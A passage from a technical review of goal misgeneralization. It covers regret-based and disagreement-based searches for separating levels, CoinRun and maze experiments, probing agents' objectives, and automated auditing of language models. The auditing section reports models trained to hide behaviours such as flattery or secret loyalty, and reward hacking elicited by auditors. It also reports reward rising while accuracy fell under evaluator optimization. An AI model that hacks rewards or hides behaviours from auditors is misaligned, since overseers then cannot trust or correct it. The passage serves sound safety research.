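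In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when separating levels made up 1 per cent of the underlying supply of levels. ACCEL with exact regret values still performed well in all three environments at 0.001 per cent. Its edits in those runs could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so it had to find the rare examples and vary them. When the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with no separating levels in the supply. The range of permitted edits can therefore matter more to a search than the levels it starts from.

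Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return. That meant computing a shortest path in the cheese mazes and comparing 21,600 collection orders for each level in keys and chests. Without a solver to compute the best possible return, the adversary estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. If an agent always runs to the corner and has never reached the cheese in some level, its highest return there is zero. Its estimated regret is then also zero, and the search discards a level it should have kept. Keys and chests came close to this case, because an agent is unlikely to score highly by chance when chests are scarce. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse there than standard training. A fully trained agent explores little, so anyone searching with one needs a solver or a second agent trained to earn the reward in the same levels.

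High regret also picks out capability failures, since an agent stuck behind a wall loses as much reward as one that runs expertly to the wrong place. If researchers have a proxy $\tilde R$ in mind, they can search for levels where the agent succeeds at the proxy and fails at the reward. A simple score for this, when returns cannot be negative and both objectives are achievable, is

$$S(\theta)=\frac{V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)}{\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)}\times\frac{G^{R}(\pi;\theta)}{\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)}$$

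In the corridor with the coin at cell 7, the best possible coin return is 19 and the best possible end return is 16. The comparison of three agents below treats the coin as the training reward and the end as the suspected proxy.

| Agent | Coin return | End return | Regret | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the end | 1 | 16 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Goes to the coin | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

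Regret alone ranks the motionless agent as the worst case. The score singles out the agent that pursues the proxy.

The minimax-regret researchers made a similar comparison after training. When agents earned little reward in separating cheese levels, they scored well on the proxy, which showed that they could still navigate. The researchers found a proxy harder to define for keys and chests, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. The level has only three chests, so an agent holding more than three keys has more than it can use.

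The search can start with regret, because measuring it doesn't require a guess about the proxy. Watching the agent in high-regret levels may then suggest a proxy to use in the score. But the best-scoring level out of thousands may have scored highest partly by luck, so the evidence should come from newly generated levels of the same kind.

### Training hypotheses that disagree

When researchers have no particular proxy in mind and no program computes the reward, they can train several models that all fit the training data and look for new inputs on which their predictions differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces such a method for classifiers, called DivDis. In its running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could rely on the animal and another on the background, and a single labelled picture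 of a cow in the desert would show which was right.

DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Every head learns the training labels, and a second collection of images, without labels, pushes the heads apart. The training procedure minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

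The first sum is the heads' prediction error on the training data. The second is the mutual information between pairs of heads on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head that reversed all of another's answers would depend on the same feature. An optional third term prevents a head from giving every new image the same label.

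The method then ranks the unlabelled inputs by $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$, the total difference between the heads' predictions, and a person labels the top few. If the heads predict reward instead of animals, the top-ranked inputs are candidate separating inputs.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which the background, water or land, perfectly predicted the type of bird during training. On the combination of bird and background where each method was least accurate, DivDis with two heads reached 82.4 per cent accuracy. An ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8 per cent, and the better of the two networks, chosen using labels, reached 36.0 per cent. Independent networks tend to learn the same simple feature, so training more of them may never produce the alternative hypothesis.

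Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. Their algorithm, ACE, first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly right, without receiving reward information. From the agent's first 50 steps in each level, ACE produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person could compare an image typical of each and choose the correct hypothesis. The agent then trained on it in the new levels.

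| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| ACE, after a person chose the hypothesis | 71.70% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Program that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |

The program that always moves right shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident, and the standard agent beat it by only 3.63 percentage points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. These figures come from Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect the step that produces the two hypotheses.

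Both methods relied on new data in which the correlation was already broken. For ACE, someone had moved the coins in its 50 levels. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often a misleading feature and the correct one agreed in the unlabelled data. DivDis did best when they agreed half the time, and a rival method, D-BAT, did best when they never agreed. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and if the features always agreed, neither method could tell them apart. Using the second-best network architecture or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Lee and colleagues had covered the range of possible linear classifiers in a toy problem with 20 heads, one for each hypothesis, but Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two in practice.

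Disagreement can also mean that an input is merely unfamiliar. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation of several reward models' scores to detect answers unlike those in the training data. Such an answer might separate two coherent objectives, or the models' scores for it might be arbitrary. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. They thought this was partly because its members all came from the same language model.

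Even a perfect set of hypotheses describes only the ambiguity in the training data. Researchers can use the hypotheses to choose where to test the agent, but the hypotheses come from newly trained models, so they are not evidence of which objective the agent acquired.

### Searching with a readout

If researchers have already located an objective in the network, they can use it to choose the test. Suppose a readout takes the agent's activations in a maze $x$ and returns the cell $c(x)$ that they represent as the target. A planner can work out the best route to that cell and how much training reward the route would earn. The search then looks for mazes with a large value of

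$$D(x)=\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;x)-V^{R}(\pi_{c(x)};x)$$

where $\pi_{c(x)}$ is the policy of going to the cell in the readout. The quantity resembles regret, except that the planner's route takes the place of the agent's behaviour. The agent does not have to act during the search, so what it does in the selected mazes afterwards is a fresh test of the readout's prediction.

Optimization can find the readout's mistakes. Suppose an agent pursues the cheese, and a readout identifies its target correctly in 99 per cent of mazes, so that $D(x)$ is zero in those mazes. A search through 100,000 mazes would pass over the 99,000 correct readings, and every maze it returned as "separating" would be one of the 1,000 errors. Searching more mazes would make the worst of these errors look more impressive.

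A similar failure occurs when training optimizes a language model against automated evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose reward was the average judgement of four language models on its solutions to maths problems. Its accuracy improved at first, but with further training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. A search that averages four readouts may therefore be vulnerable to the same failure.

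A second readout is more useful if the search does not use it. Researchers can train it on different examples, preferably from another layer or by another method, and apply it only to the mazes the search selects. If its errors were as rare as the first readout's and independent of them, it would misread about 10 of the 1,000 mazes that the first misread. Errors are rarely that independent, as Gleave and Irving's ensemble suggests, so a second probe nearly identical to the first adds little.

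Restricting the search to natural inputs also helps. The search should be able to move the cheese, the mouse and the walls, but not adjust individual pixels, which could change the activations without changing the maze in any way that matters. The researchers should also apply the readout to a random sample of mazes with displaced cheese. If the readout differs from the training reward in many of these mazes, the mismatch does not depend on the search, but if it differs only in the few that the search selected, a misreading is the more likely explanation. Repeating the search with a readout trained on shuffled labels would show how large a $D(x)$ optimization can produce from noise.

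### How far from training to go

A search that only maximizes separation tends to move away from the training distribution, where the agent may lose its skills, as the sphere-visiting agent did when its view was upside down. Much smaller changes can have the same effect. In keys and chests, agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests no longer performed well on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, although the walls, objects and controls were of the same kind. If the situation is too close to training, ordinary mistakes can hide the difference, as with a coin at cell 9 in the corridor.

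Researchers can manage this by pairing every separating level with a control that has the same walls, enemies and starting point, but has the coin or cheese in its usual place. If the agent fails in the control, the pair can't be used to infer its objective. If it succeeds, it can handle the layout, though the displaced object might still confuse it. Researchers can therefore move the object away from its usual place in small steps and record where the agent goes and how well it gets there. The useful range of positions begins where the two objectives lead to clearly different places and ends where the agent starts to bump into walls, hesitate or die.

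### Automated auditors for language models

For language models, researchers increasingly have another model write the test scenarios. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Petri, an auditing tool introduced in 2025. An auditor model receives a description of a behaviour and writes a scenario meant to elicit it. It then plays the user and simulates the rest of the environment, including the results of any tools the target model calls. A judge model reads the transcript and rates how strongly the behaviour appeared, by default from 1 to 10.

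A high rating does not necessarily mean that the target diverged from its training reward. One behaviour Slater and colleagues studied was reward hacking, which they defined as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. If training rewarded passing the tests by any means, a workaround that passes them is consistent with that reward. To search for separating situations, researchers would have to give the auditor two candidate objectives and ask the judge which one the target's actions served.

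In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well automated searches find known behaviours. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An investigator model then had ten guesses at each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used ordinary conversation. Letting it write openings for the target to continue as plain text made almost no difference, but when an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of such openings, the success rate rose to 58.0 per cent. With summaries of Petri transcripts, generated from the tool's standard instructions, the rate was 30.9 per cent, though the summaries helped with some behaviours that ordinary conversation often missed.

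Tools that read or alter activations performed worse than the best prompting tools. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on those trained on example conversations. Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of runs, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

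How often an auditor elicits a behaviour is also a poor measure of how often the target would show it elsewhere. Slater and colleagues ran Petri with four pairs of auditor and target, usually 20 times per condition. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, while the other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without it. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, in one from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase appeared even when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, and the increase did not recur when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently.

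In the two pairs where the codebase lowered the score, the judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic. The targets may have cheated less because the situations were more believable, or the codebase may have limited what the auditor could invent. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the scenarios without letting the auditor control them, keeping the wording and tool results constant except for one feature changed at a time.

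## Measuring what the agent does when the objectives conflict

Once researchers have a separating input, they can run the agent on it many times and count the outcomes. They need reference points to interpret the counts, because an agent can reach a coin by accident or miss one because an enemy killed it first. Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning in 2022. Other researchers have since repeated and extended several of them, and in one case changed the interpretation of the result.

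### Coins that move

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, then tested them with the coin in random places the agents could reach. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the agents still tended to run past the coin to the end of the level.

They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They recorded how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it missed the coin but reached the end on levels with moved coins. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the second rate, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. Since the two rates come from different levels, they don't show how often a moved coin caused an agent to die or get stuck. Sorting every test run into "coin", "end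 without coin" and "neither" would show this directly.

Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than a baseline agent that could not see the coin. The coin therefore had some influence on the agent's behaviour, so saying that the agent ignores it is slightly too strong.

Shah and colleagues use a scale in another experiment that also suits this one:

$$a=\frac{\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{b}}{\rho^{g}-\rho^{b}}$$

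Here $\rho^{\pi}$ is the agent's score, $\rho^{b}$ is the score of a reference policy that ignores the object, and $\rho^{g}$ is the score of one that pursues only the object. The normalized score is 0 for an agent that is indifferent to the object and 1 for one that pursues nothing else. In Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the standard agent scored 3.63 percentage points higher than the program that always moved or jumped right. An agent that got every coin would have scored 44.50 points higher, so the standard agent's normalized score is 3.63/44.50, or about 0.08.

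Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, using 10 random seeds and 1,000 test episodes. Their agents also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. As a control, they reran the same agents with the coin invisible. The average reward was nearly identical, so these agents seem to have collected coins only by accident. This differs slightly from the 2022 baseline result, and the two teams' agents also differed in algorithm, architecture and coin placement. In both results, the coin only weakly influenced the agent.

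The second team's network also had a memory, so an agent whose objective was the coin could in principle have gone back for it, even if it had predicted that the coin would be at the end. If the agents had often gone back, they would have scored better with visible coins than with invisible ones.

More varied training fixed the problem here too. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the training coins were at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the level's length, and about two thirds of the training levels had the coin away from the end.

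### Cheese in a growing region

In Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse, and the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But to the researchers' surprise, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

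The discount factor may be part of the explanation. At 0.999 per step, a detour of 10 steps reduces an agent's reward by about 1 per cent. While the region is small, an agent can head for the corner, look for cheese once it is close, and lose almost no reward. The equivalent habit loses much more in CoinRun when coins are placed randomly, because an agent that runs past a coin may miss the reward entirely.

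An agent could learn a mixture of the training reward and the simple proxy, such as "go to the corner, then look for cheese." It would look indifferent to cheese in a test with the cheese at the opposite end of the maze, and correctly trained in a test with the cheese near the corner. Researchers can detect the mixture by measuring how often the agent reaches cheese placed at a range of distances from the corner.

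### Colour against shape

In the second maze experiment, an agent trained on yellow lines could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Both were placed at random, so location did not indicate which one to pursue. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this figure. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so the agent often had only one object to choose from.

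For a rough estimate, suppose the two objects disappear independently. The agent then sees both in 40 per cent of levels, only the gem in another 40 per cent, only the line in 10 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. An agent with no preference, which goes for whatever it can see, would reach the gem first about 65 per cent of the time. The observed 89 per cent should therefore be compared with 65 per cent rather than 50, and it is still clearly higher.

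Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment in mazes of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends and with both objects clearly visible. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. To measure skill, they counted the steps an agent took to reach either object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. To measure preference, they counted how often it reached each object first. In a test with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated reaching an object first 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

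Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2022, though several equally skilful agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. The likely explanation is that agents learned to find the yellow line through different colour channels. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid has trouble seeing a green line and goes for the gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both objects and may choose the line.

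In a version with plain black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as this explanation predicts. One preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the other. One of the exceptions preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which appears in only one grid. These agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

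The 2022 result therefore does not establish that the agent sought yellow things. The goal "go to whatever is bright in the green grid" could produce many of the same choices. Testing a single training run can also be misleading. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young later found the opposite tendency in their maze agents, which generalized more by shape than by colour. They put each agent in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects, and recorded how often it reached neither object within 200 steps. Their images were larger, at 128 by 128 pixels for a maze of 8 by 8 squares. In the largest mazes of the 2022 experiment, a square was only two or three pixels wide, which made shapes hard to see. That could explain only part of the difference, because the shapes were visible to Ramanauskas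 and Şimşek's agents too. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, but their conclusion rests on a pattern across many agents with different training goals.

They also found that an agent's first goal can persist through a second stage of training. Agents that had learned to reach one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second object lacked them. The list of candidate objectives for an agent trained in several stages should therefore include the rewards from earlier stages.

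### Keys, partners and trees

An agent can also come to pursue something that was useful for earning the reward. Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game rewarded the agent only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

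The total reward can hide this behaviour. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest earns as many rewards as one that goes straight to the chests, but earns them later. A delay of 50 steps reduces a reward's discounted value by only about 5 per cent. Researchers need to record the order of the agent's actions as well as its score.

The sphere-visiting agent from Shah and colleagues' study trained with an expert partner that sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. In the tests, the partner stayed throughout. When the partner was the bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order (the "anti-expert"), the agent scored far worse than a random policy. The agent could see its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the problem.

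Nobody had designed this agent to show goal misgeneralization, so it is better evidence that such failures arise in ordinary research. However, the agent was also trained to predict where its partner was. This task did not reward following the partner, but it encouraged the network to track the partner's position and may have made following easier to learn.

In a third experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned a reward for every tree it chopped down. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best long-term policy was to leave most of them alone when they were scarce. It learned continuously, without separate training and test periods. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Once it had become good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time.

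The researchers measured what the agent was pursuing by copying its policy at different times and running each copy in worlds with 1 to 10 trees, where every felled tree immediately grew back somewhere. They scored each copy on the scale given earlier, with a random policy at 0 and a policy that always chased trees at 1. Shortly after the early peak in reward, the agent still chased trees when there were only one to three. Much later, it showed almost no attraction to trees unless there were at least seven.

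Shah and colleagues interpret the agent's early behaviour as pursuing "chop trees as fast as possible". But an agent whose objective was to maximise long-run reward would behave the same way if it had not yet learned how slowly trees grow back. The experiment therefore distinguishes two policies more clearly than two objectives.

Shah and colleagues also report two examples from language models. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknown variables. It then handled one or three unknowns correctly, but given an expression like 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6. The other example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop. They call this only a possible case, because the people rating answers during training were told to put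 helpfulness above harmlessness and might have rewarded that answer.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

The anti-expert result is hard to explain as incompetence. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1, and scoring much lower takes skill. With most proxies, reward alone can't distinguish an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong objective from an incompetent one. A CoinRun agent can't score below zero, and one that runs expertly past the coin gets the same reward as one that falls over at the start.

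The proxy score helps distinguish such agents, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also checks the training reward where the objectives agree. Different combinations of these two scores and the training reward where the objectives conflict suggest different explanations for an agent's behavior.

| Training reward where objectives agree | Training reward where they conflict | Proxy score where they conflict | Likely explanation |
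|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The agent pursues the proxy |
| High | Low | Low | It has lost its skills, or pursues something not on the list |
| Low | Low | Low | It never learned the task |
| High | High | Low | It pursues the training reward |

Averages can mislead too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that an agent that is fully capable in more than half of the levels but gets stuck in the rest might average 200 steps, worse than a random agent, even though its median is 4 steps. They rarely saw this in practice, but reporting the whole distribution avoids the problem.

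The second row of the table is the difficult one, because an agent may skilfully pursue something that nobody thought to score. A more general test would check whether any goal explains the agent's behaviour better than a fixed set of reactions does.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, devised the test behind Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares the agent mixture $p_{\text{agt}}$, an average over possible goals, with the device mixture $p_{\text{dev}}$, an average over fixed rules. If both kinds of explanation are equally plausible to begin with, then

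$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In their experiments, an object moves up, down, left or right in a grid with four coloured balloons. To calculate the agent mixture, the observer takes each balloon as a possible goal and works out the best move towards it from every cell. It assumes that an agent makes the best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$, and averages over all values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the object makes $T$ moves, $k$ of them are best for goal $R$, and there is only one best move in each cell, this gives

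$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)=\int_0^1(1-\epsilon)^k\left(\frac{\epsilon}{3}\right)^{T-k}d\epsilon=\frac{1}{3^{\,T-k}\,(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

A device chooses its move from what is in the cell in front of it and the direction of its last move. Each such combination is a context $c$. If the object has been in context $c$ a total of $T_c$ times and made move $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, averaging over all possible rules gives

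$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\prod_c\frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

This formula gives a high probability to an object that always reacts the same way to the same context, and a low probability to an erratic one.

Suppose the object makes nine moves to the right, all in the same context, and these are the best moves towards one balloon and the wrong moves for the other three. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of about 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.025, and the device mixture gives it 3! × 9!/12!, or about 0.0045, so the probability that the object is an agent is about 0.85. If the observer had started with 100 equally likely goals, only one of which fitted, the agent mixture would give the same nine moves a probability of 0.001, and the probability that the object is an agent would fall to about 0.18.

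Orseau and colleagues tried the test on several paths. The test classified an object that went straight to a balloon as an agent, along with one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified an object that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might have said the second object wanted to avoid walls.

Langosco and colleagues used a gridworld of 20 by 20 cells and treated every accessible cell as a possible goal. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

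| Policy | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the policy that goes to the old location, the difference of 15.9 means that the agent mixture makes the observed path about eight million times as probable as the device mixture does. Neither mixture explains the wandering policy well, but the device mixture does slightly better. The test does not distinguish the misgeneralizing policy from the one that follows the goal, because both go somewhere efficiently, though their rewards differ. The observer can identify the misgeneralizing policy's target by comparing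 the individual goals within the agent mixture, since the probability of each is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

The researchers scripted all four policies to behave in these ways, so the table shows that the test can distinguish idealised cases, but not how it would classify a trained network. A network may also change its target partway through a run. When Orseau and colleagues moved their object towards one balloon and then another, the device explanation scored 64.5 and the agent explanation 92.1, where lower is better. Allowing for agents that switch goals improved the agent explanation's score to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for this, so their version of the test could mistake an agent with changing goals for a device.

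The choice of devices matters as much as the choice of goals. Devices in the grid could react only to the cell ahead, whereas a CoinRun network takes the whole screen as input. A device that received its position as input could follow the shortest route to a cell by having one rule for each position. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions and call the probability subjective.

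Both mixtures make the method harder to use in large environments. The agent mixture requires working out the best behaviour for every possible goal, and the device mixture learns from repeated contexts, but full screens of pixels would rarely repeat. In CoinRun, researchers therefore use scores and recordings to judge whether the agent is still acting competently.

### What behaviour leaves open

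Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their results. For example, a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading for the tall wall there, though their experiment with a passable wall favoured "move right". Further tests can rule out these alternatives one at a time, but others will always fit the same behaviour.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight a score by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The customer has made two choices, which the assistant's weights $c$, $s$ and $n$ can explain if

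$$3c\ge s,\qquad n\ge c+s,\qquad c+n\ge s$$

The customer's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, all negative because she dislikes all three features. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also satisfy the inequalities, and an assistant with those weights prefers expensive flights at night. In the researchers' test, it books the flight she would like least. Her real weights can't explain that booking, but 0.999, −5 and 2 could explain it as well as 1, −5 and 2. In this example, anyone can find out which weights the assistant has by reading them in the program.

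A CoinRun agent might have no goal of this kind, only a habit of running right and jumping when something is in the way. A high score on the agents-and-devices test would not rule this out, because the test compares descriptions of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead. The easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it wants to win, even though it only reacts to the board.

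Even very thorough measurements of an agent's preferences can leave open how its network produces them. Brown and Young summarized each of their agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters, with ten numbers. They calculated these numbers from the agent's training history, using a model fitted to the choices of many agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage could predict the choices of agents with two. But the model never uses a network's activations, so its success cannot show whether the network represents anything like those ten values or produces the same choices through a large collection of learned reactions.

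## Reading an objective from the network and checking the reading

To distinguish an agent whose objective is to reach the end of a level from one with a habit of running right, researchers need a way to read the agent's objective from its activations. This readout should work on ordinary training inputs, so that researchers can predict what the agent will do on an input where the two would act differently before they run the agent on it. The readout should mean the same thing on that input as it did in training, and it should detect something the agent uses to choose its actions.

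### How a probe can change its meaning

Suppose that levels in the corridor vary in length, and that a network represents the coin's position $c$ and the wall's position $w$ equally strongly. Researchers train a linear probe to report the coin's position, and it learns the weights $a$ and $b$ in

$$\hat c = a\,c + b\,w$$

In every training level the coin is at the wall, so $c = w$ and any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score. In a level with the coin at cell 2 and the wall at cell 8, a probe with weight $a$ on the coin's cell returns $8 - 6a$, which could be the coin's cell, the wall's cell or anything in between. A standard penalty on large weights would set both weights to one half, so the probe would return cell 5, which is empty.

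Researchers can avoid this by fitting the probe on levels where the coin and the wall are apart. This doesn't train the agent, because its weights stay fixed. They can label these levels with facts such as the coin's position, but not with the agent's objective, which is what they are trying to find out. If they use the agent's final position as the label, the probe will predict behaviour, and its agreement with behaviour will no longer be independent evidence of an objective. So they have to find a representation of some place or object, check that it still represents the same thing off-distribution, and then show that the agent uses it to decide where to go.

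### The critic in CoinRun

The critic already outputs an estimate of future reward. If that estimate rises when something comes into view, the agent may value that thing, but the rise alone does not establish this.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how much the estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. These highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps were less reliable at showing whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, since dangerous buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise it. The researchers therefore considered only the strength of each object's influence, and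 concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, though the coin might matter somewhat.

These readings suggest that the objective is "reach the wall". The experiment with a passable wall tested this. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would usually have been in training. If the actor had shared the critic's objective, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The true rate of stopping is therefore unlikely to be above about 2.6 per cent.

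The critic did respond much more to the wall than to the coin, so the reading of the critic was accurate, but it identified the wrong objective for the actor. The actor and critic are separate output stages on top of a shared image-processing network, so a feature in the shared layers might influence only the critic. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent's goal could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function.

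A critic's estimate is a prediction of reward rather than a preference. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains that because only the coin earns a reward in CoinRun, the value of a situation is the probability of completing the level, discounted for delay. When an agent that runs past coins reaches the end of a level with no coin there, the correct value is close to zero. The critic's high estimate is then a false prediction of reward, which does not by itself show that anything in the agent prefers walls.

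### Tracing and removing features

Hilton and colleagues had earlier trained their own CoinRun agent, with the coin always at the end of the level, and traced its critic's estimates back to features in a hidden layer. If $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for a screen $x$, and $F$ is the function that computes the estimate from them, their attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha \odot A(x)$$

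This scales the activations up from zero and adds up what each one contributes along the way. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. The contributions sum to the difference between the critic's estimate for the screen and its estimate when the whole layer is zero. Coins usually raised the estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws lowered it.

Coins and long walls appeared together at the end of every level, so this doesn't establish that the agent values coins. Hilton and colleagues give the example of an estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network might add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Both would make the same estimates throughout training. Attribution could distinguish these networks, but its results would apply to displaced coins only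 if the networks recognised a coin without a wall beside it. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature and raised the critic's estimate from 95 to 98 per cent. A feature like this may respond differently to a coin in the middle of a level.

The researchers then tested some of their readings by editing the network. For a feature with direction $v$, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received the activations multiplied by

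$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}$$

which removes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the agent to fail.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
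| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

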